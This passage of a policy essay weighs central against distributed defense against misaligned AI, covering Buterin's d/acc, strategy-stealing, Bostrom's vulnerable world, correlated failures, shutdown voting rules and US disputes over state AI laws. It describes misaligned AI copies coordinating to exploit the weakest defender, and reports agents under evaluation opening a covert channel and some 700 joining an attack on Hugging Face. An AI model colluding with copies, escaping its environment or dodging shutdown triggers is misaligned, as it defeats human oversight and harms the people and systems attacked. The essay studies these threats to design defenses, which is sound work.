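As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters cut that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then take precautions that prevent 60 percent of the infections they would have passed on, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96. Each case leads to less than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks even though 40 percent of people take no precautions. Containing a pathogen with these tools therefore depends on something closer to the sum of people's efforts, unlike preventing its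 release, which is a weakest-link good.

Such technology could also reduce spillovers. If better filters and detectors lowered the spillover in the two-region example from 0.3 to 0.1, local choice would become better than a uniform center. Similarly, if pump controllers shipped with secure settings, Braham would need less outside help and no additional employee.

D/acc would expand the local role in using these tools much more than in making them. A town can maintain its own air filters, but it probably can't design the detector, identify a new virus or prove that a controller's software is free of a certain kind of flaw. D/acc would also do little about cryptographic weaknesses that affect everyone, or about a misaligned system that could defeat every local defense.

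Buterin objects to central control because the center can itself be a source of danger. He suggests that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and says that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is stronger because the origin of the virus remains disputed. A health department that tested ventilation itself had a chance to notice the organization's mistake, which a department relying entirely on its advice would have repeated.

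Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over while doing catastrophic harm. This would give them a reason to improve security, but a small town could never pay for a catastrophe and can't inspect all the software it buys. A standard of due care would be fairer. It could require the town to keep its controllers off the public internet and install patches by the deadline, and make the manufacturer liable for flaws it should have fixed.

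The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that developers might build AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later, which may leave too little time to fill the world with air filters and secure controllers. He would try liability first. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

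In one version of Buterin's plan, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The hardware would be built so that the same signatures worked for every chip, and nobody could shut down only a rival's data centers. The plan thus includes a global function, and each of the three bodies could still stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign.

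## Whether many defenders can match a fast, unified opponent

Even with Buterin's weekly approvals, a hostile AI system might have several days to act before the last approval expired. Shared defense is hardest against an opponent that acts at computer speed and never has to persuade its allies, and the threat of such an opponent is the best reason to put one authority in charge.

### The case for a single defender

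The argument has four premises:

1. Copies of a misaligned AI would act as one.
2. They would act faster than separate authorities can consult each other.
3. Divided defenders leave gaps.
4. One gap is enough.

If all four are true, careful work in most places can't make up for a lapse in one, and people would be safer under a single authority that sees everything and can act at once.

Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, which gives them some advantages over human conspirators, who have to recruit strangers and worry about informers. If a misaligned AI's goal is a particular outcome in the world, its copies probably share that goal and can guess what the others will do. But identical training can also produce rivals. If each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, it has no reason to help another copy earn one.

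Experiments have not shown that copies of a model reliably act as a single agent. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same model in a group and told them to maximize the group's revenue. An agent lost nothing by helping, yet some groups did well while others achieved almost nothing, and more capable models were not more cooperative. The study used 2025 models, and later ones may do better. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that pairs of agents did worse than the best that one agent achieved alone, and *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents broke commitments and misjudged their partners even when they could talk. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed how much they cooperated, but whether they cooperated more or less depended on their instructions.

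Training seems to strongly affect whether a model identifies with its copies. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that open-weight models almost never called an identical copy "me," but usually did after training on certain statements about what they were. A model that identifies with its copies doesn't necessarily share a plan with them, though it may be more willing to let one replace it.

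Other evidence gives more support to the premise of a unified opponent. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) found that agents running on the same model sometimes used each other's work without being told that other agents existed. Some models did this almost every time and others never did. Citing an investigation by METR, the paper also describes an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating in supposedly separate environments found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the channel within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other 500 or so did not, so even this group was not fully united, but 700 is still a large number of attackers. Other research cited in the paper found that agents coordinate well with copies of their own model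 and poorly with different models, so a unified opponent is more likely to be many copies of one system than an alliance of rival developers' systems.

The premise that an AI opponent would be faster than its defenders is mostly right for anything that happens inside computers. An AI agent can exploit a software flaw in minutes, while European parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. The premise is less convincing where the AI has to wait for a factory to build equipment or a laboratory to ship a sample. One authority is also not always faster than many. A central authority has to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders back, while people on the spot can act at once if they already have permission, and many people can have it. When a short circuit hits a power line, relays at each end disconnect it within a fraction of a second without waiting for the control room.

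Divided defenders leave gaps, such as an obscure model that ten agencies all neglect. A single defender has gaps too, and fewer outsiders can notice them. Whether one gap is enough for an attacker to succeed depends on the threat. A pathogen that can reach everyone needs only one, so 100 jurisdictions that were each 99 percent reliable would still probably suffer a release. In the summer of 2026, however, attackers reached dozens of water systems, and most of the systems kept running by hand. A misaligned AI that escaped into one data center might still need money, more hardware and human help, and its attempts to get each would give defenders another chance to catch it. One gap is much more likely to be enough if the AI could turn a small foothold into permanent control before anyone responded.

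Even if all four premises are true, they show only that divided defenders would lose, not that a single defender would win. A global defender's AI would probably run as thousands of copies of one model. If that model were secretly misaligned, those copies would be the unified opponent, and they would already control the defenses.

### Copying the opponent's strategy

Defenders may not need to be united if they can do whatever the opponent does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could gain about as much with an analogous strategy. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it.

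Christiano means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful for almost any goal. If an unaligned AI could gain power by buying chips and doing research, people with trustworthy AI could do the same. If they started with most of the world's resources, they should be able to keep roughly that share.

A made-up example shows where coordination problems weaken this reasoning. Suppose an unaligned AI has 10 units of computing power and nine groups of defenders have 10 each. The defenders could waste 80 percent of their power on duplicated work and still have 18 useful units. Delay is much more dangerous. Suppose the AI finds a way to double its computing power every month, and the defenders use the same method only after they have all agreed to it. The AI catches up with all nine together in a little over three months, or a little over three weeks if it doubles every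 week. Starting with 99 percent of the world's computing power instead of 90 percent would give the defenders only about three and a half more doublings before the AI caught up.

The nine groups need to agree only on strategies that require them to pool their resources or all stop doing something, such as selling computing power to unknown customers. Each could buy chips without asking the others, and each starts out as large as the AI. An AI whose copies act as one could begin a joint strategy immediately, but the defenders would have to wait for the slowest necessary member to agree.

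People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, argued more generally that people make mistakes a superhuman strategist would not, and that an AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the AI would act on a broader request, roughly to acquire flexible influence while leaving its user in control. That helps if the AI can pursue a plan its user doesn't fully understand, but then the user has to trust it. Christiano was also concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

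Defenders cannot usefully copy some of an opponent's strategies. People need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them with a pathogen, but they could not threaten it the same way. The air filters and local vaccine production that Buterin wants would reduce this asymmetry but not remove it.

Wei Dai argued that if nobody can make the strategy-stealing assumption true, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising anywhere, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good argument for having many defenders only while they have AI they can trust and time to copy what works.

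### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader case for stronger central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

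Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would only slow the secret's spread, and no government could confiscate every piece of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people. He considers it lucky that real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

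Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause a catastrophe even if it harmed them greatly. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

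Since people's motives are hard to change, Bostrom concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. If a state refused to monitor its citizens, someone there could release a pathogen that killed billions, so other states could not accept its refusal. He doubts that governments could wait for the danger to become clear. Countries have failed for decades to remove the threat of nuclear war, but a dangerous biological technique might spread within days of its publication, so the means of stopping it would have to exist already.

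Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not claim that global surveillance would be desirable overall. A world government could become a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that most dangers can be countered in more than one way. Strict surveillance could prevent bioterrorism, but so could cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. It argues that free and rapid research is more likely to find a countermeasure in time, and that a global state's mistakes would last longer because nobody outside it could correct them. Rules may also restrain the wrong people. An international ban on a cheap method of enriching uranium, for example, would stop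 companies that make reactor fuel but might not stop a government that wanted a bomb.

This reply is strong when defenders have time, but speeding up research does not speed up everything else. An AI system might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to people. If AI accelerates weapons and antidotes equally, the attacker gains whenever the antidote takes longer to deliver.

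In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds two points to Bostrom's policies. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so they can recognize a black ball before anyone draws it. He also argues that totalitarian rule helps create people who want to destroy civilization. His main illustration is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist brutalized during China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make a surveillance state partly responsible for the threat it exists to prevent. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response written before Bostrom's paper was formally published, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against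 relying too heavily on governance.

AI also changes what a government would need to watch. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag whose cameras and microphones send recordings to AI systems, which look for suspicious behavior. If those systems were misaligned, the tags would give them an effective way to control people. As long as dangerous AI needs a large data center, inspecting data centers would intrude on people much less than the tags would.

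Bostrom's argument leaves open who should hold the power to prevent devastation. He says one dominant superpower would be enough for that narrow purpose, but he also considers surveillance that works only when several independent parties give permission. His hypothesis supports having a very reliable ability to stop certain acts, and several authorities might hold that ability together if they could decide quickly enough.

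### Backups that fail together

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government, which reformers usually treat as waste, can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts. A car with two separate braking systems can still stop if one fails. Similarly, when two agencies watch for the same danger, one may catch what the other misses.

Suppose a misaligned model must get past three layers of defense to reach a town's water supply: the developer's tests, the cloud company's monitors and the utility's controls. If each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This is a strong argument against the claim that an attacker needs only one gap, because the attacker has to find a gap in every layer.

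That result depends mostly on the layers failing independently. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the layers share a flaw that defeats all of them, the chance of total failure rises from 0.1 percent to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, roughly fifty times higher.

| Layers of defense | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
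| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If there is a 5 percent chance that the layers of defense share a flaw, going from three layers to five hardly reduces the risk. Cutting that chance to 1 percent removes most of the remaining risk. Defenders who already have several layers should therefore put more resources into making them different from one another than into adding another.

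Separate organizations can share the same flaws. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organizations that had little in common except their supplier.

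AI defense could easily repeat this pattern. Fifty countries might each have their own monitoring agency but all run their monitors on the same two or three models. If agents cooperate best with copies of themselves, the worst monitor for a suspect model may be another copy of it. A hand-operated valve shares few flaws with any AI system, which is another reason to keep manual controls that look inefficient in normal conditions.

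A single defender using one model, one supplier and one chain of command would be the most vulnerable to a shared flaw. A unified opponent made up of copies of one AI has the same weakness. If defenders find a reliable way to detect or disable one copy, it will probably work on the rest until the AI changes itself, and defenders can extend that advantage by sharing the method.

### What the record covers

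Most of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from settings without a fast, unified opponent. The fishers and farmers whom Elinor Ostrom studied were trying to restrain each other, and they usually wanted the resource they shared to last. The police forces studied did face criminals, but a burglar could not check every town for the weakest department in one night or copy himself.

Climate change is a closer match in scale. In a 2009 World Bank working paper and a 2010 article, Ostrom argued against waiting for one global treaty, because decisions at every level from households to nations cause emissions. Cities and regions could begin at once, partly for their own benefit, since cutting fuel use also cleans the air and lowers bills. They could learn from each other's experiments and build the trust that a larger agreement needs. She acknowledged that polluters might move to places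 with weaker rules and that some governments would rely on others to cut emissions.

Since then, countries and cities have tried much of what she recommended, with mixed results. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Thousands of European towns have joined the Covenant of Mayors, which asks them to plan and report emissions cuts. Angel Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that about 60 percent of more than 1,000 member cities were on course to meet their targets for that year. That is encouraging, but the towns that joined may have been willing to act anyway, and some targets were easier than others.

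Local experiments have also spread more widely. In the mid-1990s, the German city of Aachen began paying owners of solar panels enough to cover their costs. A national law extended the idea in 2000. The resulting demand helped the industry grow, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s. Having many centers of governance has also kept some climate efforts going when one center gave up. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, but about two dozen of its states formed an alliance to keep pursuing the agreement's goals.

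The combined result is much less impressive. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 32 billion metric tons in 2009 to about 38 billion in 2025. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with projections of 3°C to 3.5°C ten years earlier. Many centers have slowed the growth of the problem without solving it, and nobody can say how well a strong treaty would have worked, because governments never agreed on one.

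Experience with climate policy supports polycentric governance as a way to begin without general agreement, but it gives little reason to think that many defenders can act fast enough against AI. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a city that cuts emissions ten years late still helps, and every ton it avoids counts no matter what its neighbors do. Misaligned AI, unlike climate change, might search for the weakest defender, and a response that comes even days late might not help at all.

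The response to Conficker, a computer worm, is a smaller but closer comparison. In late 2008, the worm began to infect millions of Windows computers. Each day, every copy generated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a volunteer group and took control of the addresses before the worm's creators could. The creators responded with a new version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over about 110 national and other domains, starting on April 1, 2009. The group had about four weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and most did. The group largely kept the creators from controlling the infected computers, but it could not remove the worm from them, and millions stayed infected.

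A loose coalition contained the Conficker worm even though its copies acted as one. However, the defenders could read the worm's code and knew what day it would change. A capable AI could choose when to act and change its plan after seeing the defenders' plan.

### Stopping a system before everyone agrees

Four weeks may be far too long, so defenders need to do most of their arguing beforehand. Shutdown authority is the power to order an AI system to stop running. Those who hold it can act quickly if they have already agreed on who may give the order, what evidence justifies it and which machines it covers.

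American stock exchanges do something similar. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before late afternoon, they all stop trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges are separate businesses, but none has to persuade the others that investors are panicking, because they agreed on the threshold in advance.

Useful triggers for AI would also be events that people can check quickly, such as a copy of a model running outside its developer's control or a sudden loss of the records that monitors depend on. The response could widen as evidence builds. A utility could disconnect its own system within seconds, and a cloud company could suspend the model on its machines within minutes. A national authority might then have an hour to decide whether to stop every copy in the country. None of them would have to wait for a world body, which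 could decide over the following days whether to extend or lift the stop.

Someone must still judge whether an agreed trigger has occurred. Suppose five authorities watch the same model. In a real emergency, each has a 90 percent chance of ordering a stop. In a harmless incident, each has a 2 percent chance of ordering one by mistake. If they judge independently, the rule for combining their votes greatly affects how often they miss a real emergency or order a stop by mistake.

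| Who can stop the model | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of stopping it for a harmless incident |
|---|---|---|
| One authority acting alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| All five together | 41% | Almost zero |

Critics of divided defense usually have in mind a rule that requires everyone's consent, which works very badly. If any two of the five can order a stop, they do better than a single authority on both counts. They don't need to meet, since the stop takes effect when the second order arrives. The advantage would shrink if all five relied on the same faulty monitor. Because governments can abuse emergency powers, a stop should end after a short fixed time unless a wider group renews it.

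A mistaken stop could also hurt people if hospitals or power grids depended on the model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists "generalizable shutdown and handoff" and "shareable execution control" among 29 directions for technical research. A handoff safely passes the model's work to people or another system, and shared control lets several parties decide together whether a system runs. Both would make defenders more willing to order a stop on uncertain evidence, but they wouldn't help against copies of the model on unknown computers or in a country that ignores the order.

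Many of the organizations that would have to act in an emergency don't know each other's plans. Frontier developers have published conditions under which they will tighten safeguards or withhold a model, but Mengesha points out that these policies focus on the developers themselves. They don't specify what should happen if a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further, which would leave everyone unsure how serious the danger was. Cloud companies, utilities and governments would then be discussing their responses for the first time during the crisis.

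Mengesha's registry of emergency plans is meant to make that conversation happen earlier. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, and each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organization would do and which resources it had set aside. For example, a cloud company might plan to cut off a suspect model within ten minutes, while a hospital on the same service planned to rely on that model during emergencies. The registry's staff could find the conflict and have the hospital arrange a backup, though the registry would not have the power to shut anything down.

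Other fields have similar tools. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events lets officials in different countries describe an accident in the same terms. AI incidents are harder to classify, since a cyberattack might disable a laboratory's safety systems and cause a biological threat. Nuclear and health officials also had decades to learn from their mistakes, and Mengesha thinks there may not be that much time with AI.

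Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and would begin with national registries, agreements between two countries or trials in a single industry. Their procedures would need to be compatible but not identical. Incentives tied to the plans could help, such as easier access to public computing power for organizations with better plans. But companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. The panel might also imagine the wrong emergencies, or ignore some under pressure from companies.

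Defenders also need to keep their plans secret, because a misaligned AI that read them would know which triggers to avoid and which defender would respond last. Mengesha would let the registry publish its scenarios widely while restricting access to the responses. Organizations could also keep their most sensitive plans on paper. Regular exercises would then matter more than the written plans, especially if the organizers sometimes cut off communications so that each defender had to act on what it had already agreed to do.

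## Whether nested authorities keep power dispersed

A rule that lets any two of five authorities stop a dangerous model works only while the five remain independent. If one of them pays the others' staff, or supplies the AI that all five use to judge an emergency, it may in effect be the only authority. Every shared service in a nested defense carries a similar risk. Towns, states and nations that share a laboratory to save money, for example, may later come under the control of whoever runs it.

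### Four premises

The argument that nested authorities can share costs without gathering power in one place has four premises:

1. Most of the savings from scale come from producing a service, rather than from deciding what the service should be.
2. A community can have someone else do the work and still make the decisions.
3. A shared producer can't turn its position into control over its customers.
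4. If a producer or a higher authority tries to take control anyway, the smaller units can resist together.

The premise about savings holds well for testing models and writing patches, as it did for police laboratories. But some savings come from making a decision only once. Drivers are safer when everyone keeps to the same side of the road, and towns can't get that benefit by contract while each picks its own side. Similarly, defenders need a common format for reporting incidents, and a developer spends less if it follows one set of rules instead of fifty. Smaller units have to give up some choice to get these savings. Adopting a common format takes away very little of a town's independence, but giving a central office the right to add new duties to the format could take away a lot.

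Lakewood showed that a city can buy policing and still decide how much it wants. AI makes it harder to keep providing a service separate from making decisions about it. Suppose a national center's AI finds 200 flaws in a town's equipment and ranks them by danger, and the town has time to fix 20 this month. The town formally decides which ones to fix, but a technician who can't check the ranking will probably fix the top 20. The center would then have made the decision without giving an order. A second ranking from an unrelated model would give the technician a real choice, at least where the two disagreed.

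AI may also weaken an old reason for leaving decisions local. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge that people have of their own circumstances. A distant agency doesn't know when a town's water tower is full, but an AI system connected to every tower's sensors would. Since the town's operator would no longer be the only one who knows when to stop the pumps, the town would have to defend local control by arguing that nobody should be able to stop every town's pumps at once.

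The premise about shared producers is the weakest of the four. The sole supplier in the earlier shared-laboratory example could take nearly all the savings for itself or force its preferred policy on both regions. Suppliers have used this kind of leverage, even over a country at war. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service, and had no comparable alternative. In September 2022, Elon Musk, who controlled the service, refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships.

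### What holds a federation together

If a shared producer or a higher authority can gain control, whether power stays dispersed may depend largely on whether the smaller units can resist. The American political scientist William Riker argued in his 1964 book *Federalism* that federations begin as bargains. Leaders of separate governments give up some independence because they want to counter a military threat, or pose one, and can't do it alone. AI threats could lead to a similar bargain.

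Riker thought that political parties did more than written constitutions to determine whether such a bargain lasted. Where one disciplined party runs both the national government and the provinces, provincial leaders owe their careers to the national leadership and rarely defy it. The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to secede, but this meant little while the Communist Party chose the republics' leaders. National leaders have much less control over politicians who can win local office without the party's help.

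Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast developed Riker's problem in a 2005 article, *Self-Enforcing Federalism*. A center strong enough to make every unit contribute may also be strong enough to take whatever it wants. If the center is too weak, the units free-ride, as American states did in the 1780s when they paid only part of the money Congress requested. A federation enforces itself when the units gain from belonging, the center can punish units that don't contribute, and the units can act together to punish the center if it oversteps.

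The farming and port regions show why joint resistance is difficult. Suppose a region loses 3 if the center takes over its defenses, and any region that resists loses 1. The center backs down only if both resist. If it moves against both at once, each region loses 1 if both resist, 3 if it gives in, and 4 if it resists alone, so each should do what it expects the other to do.

The center has a better chance if it moves against only the farming region. The port region then has to lose 1 to protect its neighbor. Let q be the chance that the center will later turn on the port region, and suppose the farming region will help then only if the port region helps now. If the port region helps, it loses 1 now and may lose 1 again later, for an expected loss of 1 + q. If it refuses, its expected loss is 3q. Helping is therefore better only if q is more than a half. If the center offers the port region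 0.5 to stay out of the fight, the cutoff rises to three-quarters. A center can divide its opponents by paying one of them or by convincing one that it will be left alone.

Clear written limits on a center's powers make resistance easier because the regions can recognize a violation at the same moment. If no emergency order may last more than thirty days, for example, every region knows to object on the thirty-first, whereas under a general rule against abusing power, each region has to guess what the others will tolerate.

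Even so, units often fail to act together. In 1798, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. The legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky declared the law unconstitutional and asked the other states to join them, but none did. The law expired in 1801, as Congress had scheduled, after voters had turned against the party that passed it.

Jenna Bednar, another political scientist, describes three dangers in *The Robust Federation* (2009):

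- Encroachment occurs when a higher authority takes powers left to lower ones. A national agency might take over a utility's pumps in an emergency and keep them afterward.
- Shirking occurs when a unit doesn't do its share. A state might accept money to inspect its utilities and leave many of them uninspected.
- Burden-shifting occurs when a unit makes others pay for its choices. A state might attract a data center with lax rules while most of the potential harm falls on other states.

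A remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, a center that gains the power to punish states for shirking can also use it to encroach on them. Bednar argues that a federation needs several safeguards that make up for each other's weaknesses. A state's threat to leave may deter major violations, but it isn't credible for minor ones, so courts and elections have to deal with those.

A central government's reliance on local officials is another safeguard, although few constitutions mention it. About half of American states allow recreational marijuana even though federal law bans it, and the federal government has too few agents to enforce the ban without local police. The Supreme Court strengthened this safeguard in *Printz v. United States* (1997), ruling that Congress could not order county sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns.

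AI could remove much of the protection that comes from local people's ability to refuse a central agency. An agency whose AI agents could monitor networks and install software everywhere would no longer need a sheriff or a technician to cooperate. Manual controls at a water plant protect against attackers, and they also leave someone in the town with the practical ability to refuse the agency.

### Safeguards and how they fail

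One way to limit a shared authority is to give it a single task. An office that only keeps a register of chips can't order a shutdown, and it has little reason to ask for money or staff for anything else. New York's Triborough Bridge Authority shows how this limit can fail. It was supposed to close once tolls had paid off its bonds, but its head, Robert Moses, drafted an amendment that let it keep issuing new ones. He then used the tolls to build on a huge scale, and the city's mayors had little control over him. He also held as many as twelve public posts at once, so he ran several authorities that were separate only on paper. It would help to bar anyone from leading two bodies at once and to deny a body its own source of revenue.

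A body without its own revenue depends on its funders. The MS-ISAC's troubles after it lost its federal money are a reason to have several funders. But they can still steer the body if each pays only for what it likes. The World Health Organization, for example, gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, and donors reserve much of it for purposes they choose. Fixed contributions without conditions would solve this, but would leave members less able to punish a body that oversteps.

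Rival producers give customers somewhere else to go. In the two-region example, a second laboratory uses up the entire saving from sharing, but in a larger group it adds very little to each region's cost. If fifty regions shared one laboratory that cost 1, each would pay 0.02. With two laboratories, each would pay 0.04, compared with 1 for a laboratory of its own. For large groups, keeping the laboratories in real competition is harder than paying for them. The two might merge or rely on the same AI model, and a region whose records are all in one laboratory's system might find it too expensive to switch.

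A right to withdraw limits how much a center can demand, because no member has to accept a worse deal than it could get outside. The right does little for a small town that closed its own laboratory and can't afford another. Withdrawal can also endanger everyone else when protection depends on the weakest member. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members should therefore be freer to leave a shared service than a minimum standard. A town could stop using a national testing center, for example, but still have to keep its pump controllers off the public internet.

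Emergency powers are safer if they expire, although renewal can become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than forty-five years. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and any further extension needs 60 percent. An order to shut down an AI model could work the same way, so that a government would need broader support to keep the model off for longer.

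Courts can enforce all of these limits, but they may read a center's powers broadly. In 1942, the Supreme Court let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Nearly any use of AI would have a larger spillover than that. A center can also use money to get around a legal limit. In 1987, the Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. By the following year, every state had set its drinking age at 21.

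### The American dispute over state AI laws

The United States is now testing several of these safeguards. Under its Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or bar them from exceeding the federal standard (a ceiling).

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state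 law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. EFF, a digital rights group, had argued that the moratorium would freeze regulation and that Congress responds to new technology much more slowly than states do.

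The White House then tried other methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these efforts from December 11, 2025, when President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law.

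A central authority can use lawsuits and funding conditions to put pressure on one state at a time, as in the example of the farming region. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already delayed the original law in 2025 after objections inside the state. The pressure did not stop New York and Illinois, which both enacted their laws after the December order.

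### Three years without state rules

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, Section 121 would have barred states and localities from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used the models.

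The draft also contained substantial federal rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handled catastrophic risks, including foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

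Even informed readers disagreed about whether the draft would override existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override safety laws like those in California and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's language could preempt all three frontier laws. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" them, but Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, so DLA Piper's reading seems safer. Under the plan from Trahan's office, state attorneys general would still have enforced the federal standards. This nearly reverses Lakewood's arrangement, because Congress would have made the decisions while the states did some of the work.

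The draft's sponsors feared that inconsistent state rules would slow American companies down. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warned that a patchwork of fifty laws would help China and do little for consumers. The cost of compliance alone is a modest argument, since these laws apply only to companies with enormous revenues. A developer can meet both California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Conflicting rules would be a much bigger problem, for example if one state required a developer to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret.

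Fiscal equivalence provides a better argument for one national rule. A frontier model can affect people in every state, so they should all have a say in how its developer tests it. If New York has the strictest rules and companies follow them everywhere, its voters are making policy for Texans, who can't vote there. Or no state may act, because each can wait for another to take on the political burden. By this reasoning, rules for testing frontier models belong at the national level or higher.

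That conclusion assumes the national government will do the job, which opponents of the draft doubted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Three years is also a long time in a field where California, New York and Illinois passed their laws within about ten months.

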